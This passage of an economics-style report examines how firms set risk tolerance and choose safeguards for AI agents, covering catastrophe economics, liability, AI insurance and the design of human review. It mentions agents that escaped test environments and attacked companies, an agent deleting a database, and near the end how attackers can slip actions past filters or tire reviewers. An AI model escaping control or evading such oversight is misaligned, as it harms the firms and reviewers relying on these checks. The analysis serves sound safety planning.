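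The firm still has to choose r, and risk-weighted theories can produce the same reversals over time as expected shortfall did in the database conversion. The result also depends on whether the firm applies the weights to single actions or to the whole year. Clatterbuck and colleagues similarly point out that someone who picks the safe option for every retirement investment is likely to end up with much less money.

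The firm's mistaken refunds cost $1m a year on average. Applying r(p) = p² to each action would double the apparent cost to $2m, while applying it to the year's total would raise it only to about $1.02m, because good and bad luck nearly cancel out over a million actions. An agent that gives extra weight to the bad outcome of every small decision would therefore be far more cautious than a firm that applies the same weighting to its yearly results.

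A defender of expected utility can ask why anyone should weight a loss by more than its probability if its utility already includes all its effects. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two possible answers. The first is that caution is a way to get what one wants. This is a weak reason to depart from the average for small, repeated losses, because the firm will end up close to the average. It is a stronger reason for a risk that the firm can take only once. The second answer is that people dislike exposure to risk itself, as someone might on learning that an adviser had gambled their pension and won. If so, the firm can include that dislike in its utilities and keep using expected utility.

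### Why large risks cannot be assessed one at a time

If disasters and the cost of preventing them are both large, a firm or a society cannot judge each safeguard separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show this with two catastrophes that are certain to happen unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption, so the two together would reduce it to a quarter of today's level. In the example, the welfare from consumption C is −1/C, so a further loss hurts more when people already have less.

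Society would sacrifice up to 40% of its consumption, now and in the future, to prevent one of the two catastrophes if nothing were done about the other. If preventing each costs 35%, each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But society would sacrifice only 60% to prevent both, not 80%. The table gives total welfare over the two periods, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
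|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent one loss and accept the other, even though the two are identical. Paying 35% to prevent the first leaves society with less to spend, so paying another 35% would hurt more.

Martin and Pindyck summarise their general result as "benefits add, costs multiply". If B is the benefit of preventing a catastrophe and K is the cost, both as proportional changes in utility, the best set of projects is the one that maximises

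(1 + the sum of all the Bs) / (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

Once society has decided to prevent one catastrophe with benefit B₁, a second project is worthwhile only if its benefit-cost ratio, B₂/K₂, is above 1 + B₁, rather than just above 1 as it would be on its own. Starting with the most valuable project and working down the list can also miss the best plan. In one example with three catastrophes, preventing the worst one is the best single choice, but the best plan overall is to prevent only the other two.

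Many small projects can add up to the same problem. Suppose society would give up 2% of consumption to prevent each of a long list of threats, and preventing each one costs 1.5%. With the same welfare function, it should prevent only 17 of them, or as few as six if it has a stronger aversion to low consumption.

For most firms, oversight is too small an expense for this to matter. Martin and Pindyck agree that the ordinary cost-benefit test works for projects that are few and small compared with the whole economy. The refund check and the backups together cost $1.25m a year, which is 1.25% of the income of a firm that earns $100m but about 42% for one that earns $3m. The smaller firm should compare whole sets of safeguards, including ones that leave a serious risk in place.

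Other threats also change what a single safeguard is worth. In the two-catastrophe example, society would give up 40% of consumption to prevent one catastrophe, but only 33% if the other did not exist, because consumption is worth more when another disaster is coming. With ruin, other threats can make a safeguard less valuable, because a firm can fail only once. If a start-up has an even chance of failing this year for other reasons, removing a 1% chance of ruin raises its chance of surviving the year by only half a percentage point, from 49.5% to 50%. The backups would then improve its chance of survival by half as much as they would for an otherwise secure firm.

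### The value of keeping a choice open

A permanent loss is worse than a temporary one of the same size, even for a firm that cares only about average outcomes. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed this in 1974 in work on environmental decisions. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the result as a two-period choice between preserving a piece of land and developing it irreversibly.

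The same reasoning applies to an agent that proposes to delete an old archive. Storage costs $50,000 a year, so deleting the archive now saves $100,000 over two years. At the start of the second year, the firm will learn whether it needs the archive for a new contract. There is a 20% chance that it will need the archive, which would then be worth $400,000.

| Decision | Calculation | Average gain |
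|---|---|---|
| Delete now | $50,000 + $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Keep for both years | 20% × $400,000 | $80,000 |
| Keep for one year, then decide | 20% × $400,000 + 80% × $50,000 | $120,000 |

If the firm compared only the two permanent choices, it would delete the archive now. Waiting is worth $20,000 more, because the firm can keep the archive if it turns out to be valuable and delete it otherwise. This does not depend on any dislike of risk. If V is the uncertain value of the archive and D is the saving from deleting it in the second year, then

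E[max(V, D)] ≥ max(E[V], D)

The left side is the average result of choosing after learning V, and the right side is the result of choosing beforehand. OECD's *Quasi-option value* measures the option's value as the gain over the best permanent choice, a gain of $20,000 here. Fisher's environmental version compares waiting and learning with waiting without learning, a difference of $40,000.

Being able to reverse the deletion would be worth even more. With a backup that it could restore a year later, the firm could delete the archive now, save $50,000 in the first year, and still recover the archive if needed. The average gain would be $170,000 before the cost of the backup. The firm should therefore pay up to $50,000 for the backup if it could otherwise wait, and up to $70,000 if it otherwise had to decide today. Chen's toll on irreversible actions charges for their extra risk, but in this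 example even a firm that is indifferent to risk has a reason to charge for them.

The value of waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. If the firm would know no more next year than it does now, it would gain only $80,000 by waiting and should delete the archive at once. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, waiting avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. An agent that has detected an intruder copying customer data faces the same problem, because the intruder may have the data before a person can approve a response.

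Evidence on the size of this value is mixed. The chapter cites a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions about the forest's worth. In a survey of 158 people about water quality at a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing now instead of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. Neither result is much evidence about agents, but a firm can estimate the value for its own common actions. For many deletions, a short delay or a temporary copy costs very little.

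### When nobody knows the probability

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that an unknown probability can make expected utility analysis fail. He called this result the dismal theorem.

His model assumes that the logarithm of society's future consumption follows a normal distribution, which has thin tails. People have to estimate the distribution's spread from a limited number of observations, so they must allow for the possibility that it is much wider than it looks. Averaging over all the possible spreads produces a distribution with heavy tails. The tails get thinner with more observations but remain heavy for any finite number of them.

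An extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable as people become poorer. If the welfare from consumption C is −1/C, the value of an extra unit is 1/C², which rises 100 times with each tenfold fall in consumption. Suppose the fall in the logarithm of consumption has a tail index of 10. A fall by 20 factors of ten is then about 1,000 times rarer than a fall by 10 factors of ten, but an extra unit is worth 10²⁰ times as much after it. Deeper collapses therefore add more and more to the average value of an extra unit, which has no limit. Taken literally, this means society should give up any amount of consumption today for one more certain unit in the future.

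Weitzman did not think that society should do this. He made the average finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he linked to the value society places on its own survival. If survival is worth 100 times current consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's level, and if it is worth 1,000 times, about 0.1%. But the average still grows without limit as the value of survival rises. The answer therefore depends on a number nobody knows, and defenders of a ruin limit make the same complaint about the cost of ruin.

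Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He explained in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that it needs both a very heavy tail and an unlimited loss of welfare. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. An absolute rule against ruin has the same absurd result. Nordhaus suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

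Nordhaus also looked for heavy tails in the economic history of 188 countries since 1950. If consumption has a power-law tail, the average is finite as long as the tail index is higher than society's aversion to risk, which Weitzman puts at about 2. Nordhaus estimated an index of 4.2 for falls in output of more than about 15%. For falls of more than 70%, his estimate was only about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, so the data do not rule out an index too low for the average to be finite. Wars and swings in commodity prices caused many of the largest falls, so those falls may be a poor guide to disasters of a new kind.

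In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman answered that the standard models of climate change also rest on arbitrary assumptions. Almost any formula can match the damage from a small rise in temperature, but different formulas give enormously different estimates for a large one. A firm would have a similar problem if it used the cost of mistaken refunds to estimate the cost of losing all its customers' records.

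Nordhaus's 2010 paper includes a practical test of whether rare disasters dominate a decision. Suppose a city plans for the worst earthquake it expects in 100 years and bans building within 100 metres of a fault. It then repeats the analysis for earthquakes expected once in 1,000 years, 10,000 years, and so on. If the best distance soon stops changing, the city can ignore rarer earthquakes. If the distance keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the analysis has no stable answer. A firm could likewise consider rarer and rarer agent failures and see whether the best set of safeguards keeps changing. It can leave out any disaster that would be equally likely and equally harmful under every option, because it cannot affect the choice.

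Weitzman made an exception for cases in which people have strong prior knowledge that the total damage is limited. A company's owners usually have this knowledge, because they can lose no more than they have invested. Customers and the public have no such assurance unless something limits what the agents can destroy. A technical cap on an agent's permissions can create that limit. If the cap holds, even a firm that knows nothing about the probability of a disaster can calculate a finite upper bound on its expected loss.

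## Whose ruin counts and who sets the tolerance

Losing the customer records (failure B) does $100m of damage, but the firm has only $25m to pay for it. Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose no more than they have put into it, so customers and creditors bear the other $75m. At a 1% chance a year, the expected annual loss is about $250,000 for the owners and $1m for everyone together. The isolated backups (safeguard Y) cap the damage at $10m, which the firm could pay in full.

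| Who bears the loss | Average yearly loss without backups | Average yearly loss with backups | Yearly value of the backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's owners | $250,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Customers and creditors | $750,000 | $0 | $750,000 |
| Everyone together | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 |

The backups cost $950,000 a year. If the firm counts everyone's losses, then, as before, it should buy them if its closure would do more than $5m of further harm. If it counts only its owners' losses, the backups cost $800,000 more than they save, and the owners would buy them only if the firm's future were worth more than $80m to them. A firm that earns $3m a year and has a future worth about $30m should therefore buy the backups if everyone's losses count, but not if only its owners' losses do.

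Other parties have different interests. An insurer that covers the first $10m of any loss would pay $10m with or without the backups, so it gains nothing from them. The developer of the agent's model may owe nothing for one firm's loss, because vendors often disclaim liability, but it could lose most of its customers at once if a flaw hit thousands of firms. A loss that barely affects the firm can also ruin a customer. If an agent wrongly freezes a shop's payments for a month, the shop may close, while the firm pays a few thousand dollars in compensation.

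### The judgment-proof problem

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this gap in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages that a court might order. Let W be the firm's wealth, L the damage from an accident, and p(x) the probability of the accident after the firm spends x on preventing it. The firm and society want to minimise different totals:

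Firm: x + p(x) × min(W, L)

Society: x + p(x) × L

With W at $25m and L at $100m, the firm stops spending when another dollar would cut its own expected losses by less than a dollar. At that point, the same dollar would still cut total expected damage by $4.

The gap is even wider for safeguards that limit damage without preventing the accident, because the owners gain nothing from reducing a loss that would still exceed the firm's reserve. Shavell also showed that a judgment-proof firm has less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would pay for damage its victims would otherwise bear.

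The legal rule can narrow the gap. Suppose the backups cost only $200,000 a year. Under strict liability, the firm pays for any damage its agents do, however careful it was. The backups save the owners $150,000 a year, which is less than they cost, so the owners don't buy them. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If a court would treat the backups as required care, buying them frees the owners from the whole $250,000, so they buy them. This works only if courts know which safeguards to require, which is hard when the technology changes every few months.

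### When a firm spends too much on its own survival

A firm's bankruptcy can also matter far more to its owners than to anyone else. When a software company closes, competitors may take over its customers and hire most of its staff.

Suppose a different failure has a 1% chance a year of causing $26m in damage, just above a firm's $25m reserve, and forcing it to close. The owners would lose the reserve and future profits worth $60m. Most of those profits would go to competitors, so the closure would cost society only $5m beyond the direct damage. Preventing the failure is therefore worth up to $850,000 a year to the owners but only $310,000 to society. If the owners bought a safeguard for $600,000 a year, they would spend $290,000 a year more than it was worth to society. A strict limit on the firm's probability of ruin could require them to buy it at an even higher price.

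*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists firms' survival motives among the distortions that can push precautions above or below the efficient level. Whether these motives lead a firm to take too much or too little precaution depends on how much of the damage falls on outsiders and how easily others can replace the firm. A hospital or a large cloud provider is much harder to replace than a maker of scheduling software.

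For society, it also matters whether firms fail separately. If 1,000 firms each have an independent 1% annual chance of ruin, about ten will fail in a typical year, and the economy can absorb that. If a flaw in a shared model instead ruins all 1,000 together once a century on average, the expected number of failures is the same, but no healthy competitors are left to take over the customers. Society can therefore judge independent failures largely by their expected harm, but it has an additional reason to limit common-cause failures. An individual firm has little reason to do so, because it is equally ruined whether or not the others fail too.

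### How insurers are treating agent losses

Insurers have to care about shared failures because one fault can produce claims on thousands of policies. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning that policies neither mentioned AI losses nor charged for them.

Some insurers are now removing that cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies. It removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, and its definition of generative AI is broad enough to include systems that write code (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). By April, state regulators had reportedly approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from corporate policies, according to the Washington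 think tank CSIS (2026) in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force and found no state-approved product that replaced the lost cover.

Cyber insurers have mostly taken a different course. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies without direct instructions. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley then reviewed their policy wording, but that insurers were mainly clarifying that existing cover applied to AI. Beazley added a "clarifying endorsement" to its cyber policy that September (Insurance Age, *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related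 cyber threats with new endorsement*, 2026).

Clearer wording may not help with losses like the deletion of PocketOS's database. Cyber policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in, and an agent that misuses access its owner gave it may not count as one. Claims Journal reports that some insurers may classify an agent's costly decision as a non-cyber event, and that parts of the industry are discussing exclusions for failures of a shared model. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026), from the insurer AXA XL, names four kinds of AI loss that involve different policies, including a data breach and an outage at an AI provider, but does not specify which policy would pay for each.

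A firm therefore shouldn't add its insurance to its reserve without checking the policy's wording. Insurers may also be withdrawing from AI coverage less than the number of exclusions suggests, because an insurer permitted to exclude AI need not do so. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions would create confusion and noted "very limited claim activity to date".

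Specialist insurers sell cover for AI, but CSIS puts their highest limits at $25m to $50m per customer. It also cites an assessment in which generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of insurability: the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and how much the insurer knows about the customer's risks. A firm trying to estimate its own probability of ruin faces much the same unknowns.

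### Losses too large for private insurance

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to struggle but cope with AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. They consider losses above about $50bn nearly uninsurable by private markets. They offer this figure as a rule of thumb, so it is better evidence of what people in the industry expect than of a precise limit.

The damage to society can also be much larger than the insured loss. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the September 11 attacks cost about $150bn in today's money, with only $56bn of that from deaths and destroyed property. Insurers then excluded terrorism from many policies. Lenders and others required that cover, so construction projects stopped and airlines grounded aircraft until governments intervened. In Trout and colleagues' worst case, an AI disaster with $100bn of direct damage could cost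 the US economy several trillion dollars over five years.

One of several proposed ways to pay for such losses is an industry mutual, an insurer that AI developers would jointly own and that would cover them all. Each developer would pay for the others' disasters, so each would have a reason to check the others' safety work, as the owners of American nuclear plants do through a similar body. But a mutual with only a few members, all building similar systems, would do little to spread the risk of a flaw those systems shared.

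Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the industry. Investors receive high interest but lose some or all of their capital if a specified disaster happens. The issuer holds the full amount in advance, which guarantees the money is there but makes the bonds expensive. They provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market.

Trout and colleagues and CSIS both look to the state to cover the largest losses, using the Price-Anderson Act for American nuclear power as a model. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500m of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13bn, and the government backstops the rest. Under those terms, a $50bn AI disaster would leave taxpayers with about $36.5bn. In exchange, the government could require security measures or charge developers a premium. If it promised the money without asking for anything in return, developers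 could take larger risks at public expense.

### Whether insurance makes firms more careful

In principle, compulsory insurance can solve the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the law required the firm in the example to insure itself against losses between $25m and $100m. Without backups, a premium equal to the expected loss would be $750,000 a year. With backups, it would be almost nothing. Buying the backups would save the owners $750,000 in premiums and $150,000 in losses of their own, a total of $900,000, which is what the backups are worth to the owners and everyone else combined.

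The result depends on the insurer checking the backups and lowering the premium. If a policy covered the whole loss for a fixed price, the backups would be worth nothing to the owners, who would have even less reason to buy them than without insurance. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay.

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates. Insurers can charge careful firms less, leave part of each loss with the customer, inspect safeguards, and refuse cover to firms that don't meet a standard. Insurance can help most where firms would otherwise take too little care, for example because they could not pay for the damage, expect a government rescue, or are racing competitors. How much of that potential insurers achieve depends on the kind of customer, risk and insurer, and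 on how the market works.

Trout considers insurance most promising for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers, because customers cannot punish a company for those risks by buying elsewhere. Trout proposes requiring leading AI developers to insure only against catastrophic risks, preferably through one specialised mutual. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned, since the developer would still bear the risk.

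Critics have good evidence. Trout acknowledges cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information instead of becoming safer. CSIS observes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security. AI insurers could easily repeat these failures, especially while they compete for a new market. Trout also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from more demand for AI insurance. Nobody has yet shown that insurance reduces harm from AI, though Trout explains how it could.

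### What AI developers and lawmakers will tolerate

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve AI developers' published policies for managing catastrophic risks. None of the policies stated how likely a catastrophe the developer would accept, expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, or documented a process for choosing that tolerance.

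Some developers did define the size of the harm. xAI's threshold for certain kinds of misuse was more than 100 deaths or $1bn in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Developers can't use either figure to set a safety budget without also deciding what probability of that harm they would accept. A $300bn loss amounts to $3bn of expected harm a year if its annual probability is 1%, but $300,000 if the probability is one in a million.

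OpenAI could not insure itself against a $300bn loss either. Its cover is reportedly about $300m, according to CSIS, or 0.1% of that amount.

Most developers instead use capability thresholds, such as whether a model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. When a model crosses one, the developer must add safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) objects that capability is only a proxy for risk, because the danger also depends on who might misuse the model and how well the victims are protected. These thresholds also give little help to a firm worried that an agent will delete its customers' records, because an agent needs no exceptional capability to do that.

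Another problem is that some developers judge their risks relative to their competitors'. The versions that Stelling and colleagues examined allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its required safeguards if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without them, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the total risk. But if ten developers each add an independent 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe, the public faces an annual chance of about 1%, even though each developer can truthfully say it adds little.

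Laws have not set an acceptable probability of catastrophe. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a leading AI model will contribute, in certain ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in property damage, in a single incident. It doesn't limit how likely such an incident may be, but it requires large developers to publish their own safety policies, with fines of up to $1m for each violation.

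The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define the risks they will accept, with a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards, but it lets developers decide how much risk to accept. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave this margin out of their thresholds.

### Safety limits in other industries

Regulators in older industries set numerical limits, and Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

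Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out general limits on tolerable risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The limit on the risk of death is about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. The limit for a single accident that kills 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year.

These limits protect people, whatever happens to the company. Ziosi and colleagues describe an international risk assessment standard that includes methods for protecting both. One method measures how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability. Another requires it to reduce safety risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". A company could easily stay within the first limit without meeting the second requirement.

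British regulators combine this second test with their numerical limits. A company normally cannot use benefits to justify a risk above the limit. If the risk is below the limit, the company must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. Applied to financial losses, this rule would favour the isolated backups, which cost only about 6% more than the expected harm they prevent.

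Regulators based aviation's limit on accident records. European guidance explains that planes had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and that system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident in 10 million hours. They then arbitrarily assumed that a plane had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour.

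No manufacturer can test a plane for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the risk from parts they can test. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the plane can fly with any one of them, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The calculation is valid only if the systems fail independently. Three AI agents that check one another's work may make the same mistake, particularly if they run on the same model, so multiplying their failure rates could make them look far safer than they are.

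Aviation also has institutions that AI lacks. The Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturer, sets the limit for American planes, and airline staff can report near misses through a confidential national system. Trout and colleagues and CSIS propose a similar database for AI incidents. But a regulator would still have to rely on expert judgement for disasters that have not happened.

A regulator that set a limit for the public would also have to divide it among companies. Suppose it accepted one $1bn disaster every ten years from the agents of 10,000 companies. If their failures were independent, each company's share would be a 1 in 100,000 chance a year. No company could work out this figure from its own reserve, because the figure depends on how many others are taking the same risk. If the companies all used the same model, the regulator could not divide the risk of a flaw in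 it among them, and would have to apply the limit for that flaw to the model's developer.

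## Which safeguards each target would fund

Once a board or regulator has set a target, the firm has to decide which safeguards to fund. A safeguard can change how often agents cause harm (frequency), how much damage each failure does (severity), how likely failures are to happen together (dependence), or how well the firm and its customers recover.

The target determines which of these changes count. Expected harm falls when failures become rarer, smaller or easier to repair, but not when they only become less likely to coincide. An exposure cap does not depend on how often failures occur. The probability of ruin depends on all four, and expected shortfall (ES) depends on all but the size of the firm's reserve.

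| Safeguard | What it changes | Expected harm | Probability of ruin | Expected shortfall | Exposure cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | Frequency | Helps if ordinary errors are costly | Helps little | Helps little | No effect |
| Review of high-stakes actions | Frequency of severe harm | Helps if severe harm is a large part of the average | Helps a lot | Helps a lot | No effect |
| Better average reliability | Frequency of common errors | Helps a lot | Helps little | Helps little | No effect |
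| Spending and permission caps | Severity | Helps if agents lose little useful work | Helps a lot | Helps a lot | The main tool |
| Backups and reversible actions | Recovery, and so severity | Depends on the cost | Helps a lot | Helps a lot | Helps if the backup survives the failure |
| Staged release | Dependence and severity | Helps with faults that show early | Helps with faults that show early | Helps with faults that show early | Limits exposure only during the trial |
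| Varied models | Dependence | No effect if the models are equally good | Helps if the firm can survive one model's failure | Helps if the mean loss is finite | Helps if each model has its own cap |
| Emergency shutdown | Severity | Helps if losses build up slowly | Helps if losses build up slowly | Helps if losses build up slowly | Helps only with a speed limit |
| Reserves | Recovery | No effect | Helps a lot unless the tail is heavy | No effect | Lets the firm accept a higher cap |
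| Insurance | Recovery | Usually costs more than it pays out | Helps up to the policy limit | Lowers the firm's share of the loss | Caps the firm's share, not the damage |

These are typical effects, and some depend on things a firm can't easily check. A more reliable model might also make rare disasters less likely, but the firm could confirm only that common errors had become less frequent.

Staged release means letting a new version of an agent do a small part of the work before it does the rest. Suppose an update contains a flaw that would make each of 1,000 agents lose $1m. If the firm updates ten agents first and the flaw appears during the trial, the loss is $10m instead of $1bn. But a trial of 10,000 actions has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a flaw that appears once in 100 million actions, so staged release gives almost no protection against a failure as rare as the loss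 of customer records.

### Random and targeted review

Which actions people review can matter more than how many they review. In the two-failure example, agents take 1 million actions a year. Mistaken refunds (failure A) cost $1m a year, and about once a century an agent destroys the customer records (failure B), which costs $100m. The firm has $25m in reserve.

Suppose the firm reviews a random 10% of actions before they take effect, and the reviewers catch every mistake they see. Alternatively, suppose failure B can arise only in an identifiable 1% of actions, such as those that write to the customer database. The firm reviews all of these, and the reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous ones.

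| | No review | Random 10% | All of the dangerous 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews per year | 0 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $2m | $1.8m | $1.1m |
| 99% ES | $101m | $91m | $11m |
| Chance of ruin per year | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Largest loss from one failure | $100m | $100m | $100m |

At one minute each, the random reviews would cost $100,000 a year. For the same money, the firm could spend ten minutes on each of the 10,000 dangerous actions. Targeted review is better on expected loss, ES and the probability of ruin, even though it catches almost no mistaken refunds. Neither kind of review helps a firm meet an exposure cap, because a reviewer can always miss the action that destroys the records.

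Targeted review also lowers the 99% ES to the same level as the isolated backups (safeguard Y), which cost $950,000 a year. But targeted review makes the $100m loss rarer without making it smaller, whereas the backups reduce it to an amount the firm can pay, which cuts the chance of ruin to about 1 in 6 million.

The two targets would fund different safeguards if failure B were much rarer. If it happened once in 1,000 years, random review would save $110,000 a year on average and targeted review less than $100,000. A firm minimising expected harm would then choose random review, while one minimising its probability of ruin would still choose targeted review.

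### When the firm cannot identify the dangerous actions

A real filter will miss some dangerous actions. If it flags a share s of them, and reviewers catch a share d of those it flags, the yearly chance of ruin is about

1% × (1 − s × d)

| Share of dangerous actions flagged | Chance of ruin per year, if reviewers catch 90% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 0.19% |
| 50% | 0.55% |
| 11% | 0.90% |
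| 1% | 0.99% |

Choosing 1% of actions at random would give the last row. At 11%, targeted review is only as good as random review of 10% of actions, but it needs a tenth as many reviews. Even a poor filter is therefore worth having if its misses are accidental. But an attacker who knows how the filter works can choose actions that it never flags, which could bring s close to zero. Random checks are harder to evade and can show the firm what kinds of mistake the filter overlooks, so it makes sense to keep some.

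Turan tested a filter on 125 actions by coding agents. Most were chosen to be difficult, such as installing a software package or running a disguised command to delete files. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. To let no dangerous action through, the filter had to send nearly all the safe ones to a person as well.

Turan also had a language model label the actions in the roles of a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about rules. The three sets of labels agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The model labeled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious one. A firm therefore can't assume that its staff would all pick the same 1% of actions as dangerous, although human reviewers might agree more and everyday work contains fewer hard cases.

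Sorting actions one at a time also fails when harm builds up over steps that look harmless. In Turan's example, an agent reads a password, writes it to a public file and publishes the file. Or suppose an agent exports 1 million customer records, 1,000 at a time. A filter that flags exports of more than 10,000 records would flag none of these, so targeted review would miss the leak.

Random review of 10% of actions would include about 100 of the 1,000 exports. If a reviewer had an independent 1% chance of noticing something odd in each one, the chance of catching the leak would be 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. In practice the chance could be far lower, because a reviewer who sees nothing wrong with one export will probably see nothing wrong with the next.

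A cap on the running total would stop the agent after ten exports, with 1% of the records gone. Chen's tolls and Mohammadi's shared account also use running totals, but for money. The firm must decide in advance what to add up, though, and a separate total for each agent would miss a leak divided among 100 agents.

### How fatigue limits review

A firm that doesn't trust its filter may be tempted to send more actions to people, but this can let more harm through. In Turan's simulation, a reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews. After that, each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%:

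reliability after n reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

The table shows the results for the 125 actions.

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when sending everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything was less safe in all three cases because routine requests used up the attention needed for dangerous ones. This result follows from an assumed fatigue curve, since Turan did not measure how real people tire. The high failure rates also reflect the difficult test set. The simulation is therefore good evidence that more review can reduce safety, but only weak evidence of how much review is best.

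Fatigue strengthens the case for targeted review. Suppose one person does all the firm's reviews over 250 working days, starts fresh each morning, and tires as in Turan's model with C at 25. With targeted review, that person would do 40 reviews a day and catch about 94% of the dangerous actions. Random review would require 400 reviews a day, and the reviewer would catch only about 29% of the mistakes in them, so it would lower expected loss by about 3% instead of 10%.

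An attacker can also tire the reviewer on purpose by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the same simulation, when the filter sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the filter sent 26%, the attack had no chance until there were about 100 harmless actions, and its chance reached the maximum of about 80% by 250.

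*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that reviewers may have stopped paying attention long before a serious failure gets through, so a clean record doesn't show that review is working. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted test cases, breaks, audits and moving people between tasks, because these still work when a reviewer's judgement has slipped. Planted cases also give the firm an estimate of d. If reviewers caught 90 of 100, d would probably be between about 83% and 94%, provided the planted cases were as hard to spot as real ones.

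### The same choice in reinsurance

Insurers face a similar choice when they buy cover from reinsurers. A proportional contract pays a fixed share of every loss, much as random review catches a fixed share of every kind of mistake. A stop-loss contract pays only the part of the year's total loss above a threshold, so it concentrates cover on the worst years.

Suppose the firm in the example can buy either of two insurance contracts, each with an expected payout of $0.9m a year. The first would pay 45% of every loss. If the firm lost its customer records, it would still have to pay $55m, more than twice its reserve. The second would pay only for losses above about $10m, so the firm would have to pay about $10m for the same loss. The standard deviation of the firm's yearly loss would be about $5.5m under the first contract and $1m under the second.

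The economist Karl Borch proved in 1960 that, among contracts with the same expected payout, the stop-loss contract leaves the insurer with the lowest variance. Let L be the year's loss and K the part the insurer keeps under some other contract, so K is never more than L. Under the stop-loss contract, the insurer keeps the smaller of L and a threshold M, with M set so that the average amount kept is the same as under the other contract.

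If L is at most M, K is at least as far below M as L is. If L is above M, the stop-loss contract leaves the insurer with exactly M, so the distance from M is zero. The stop-loss contract therefore has the smaller average squared distance from M and, since the two contracts have the same mean, the smaller variance.

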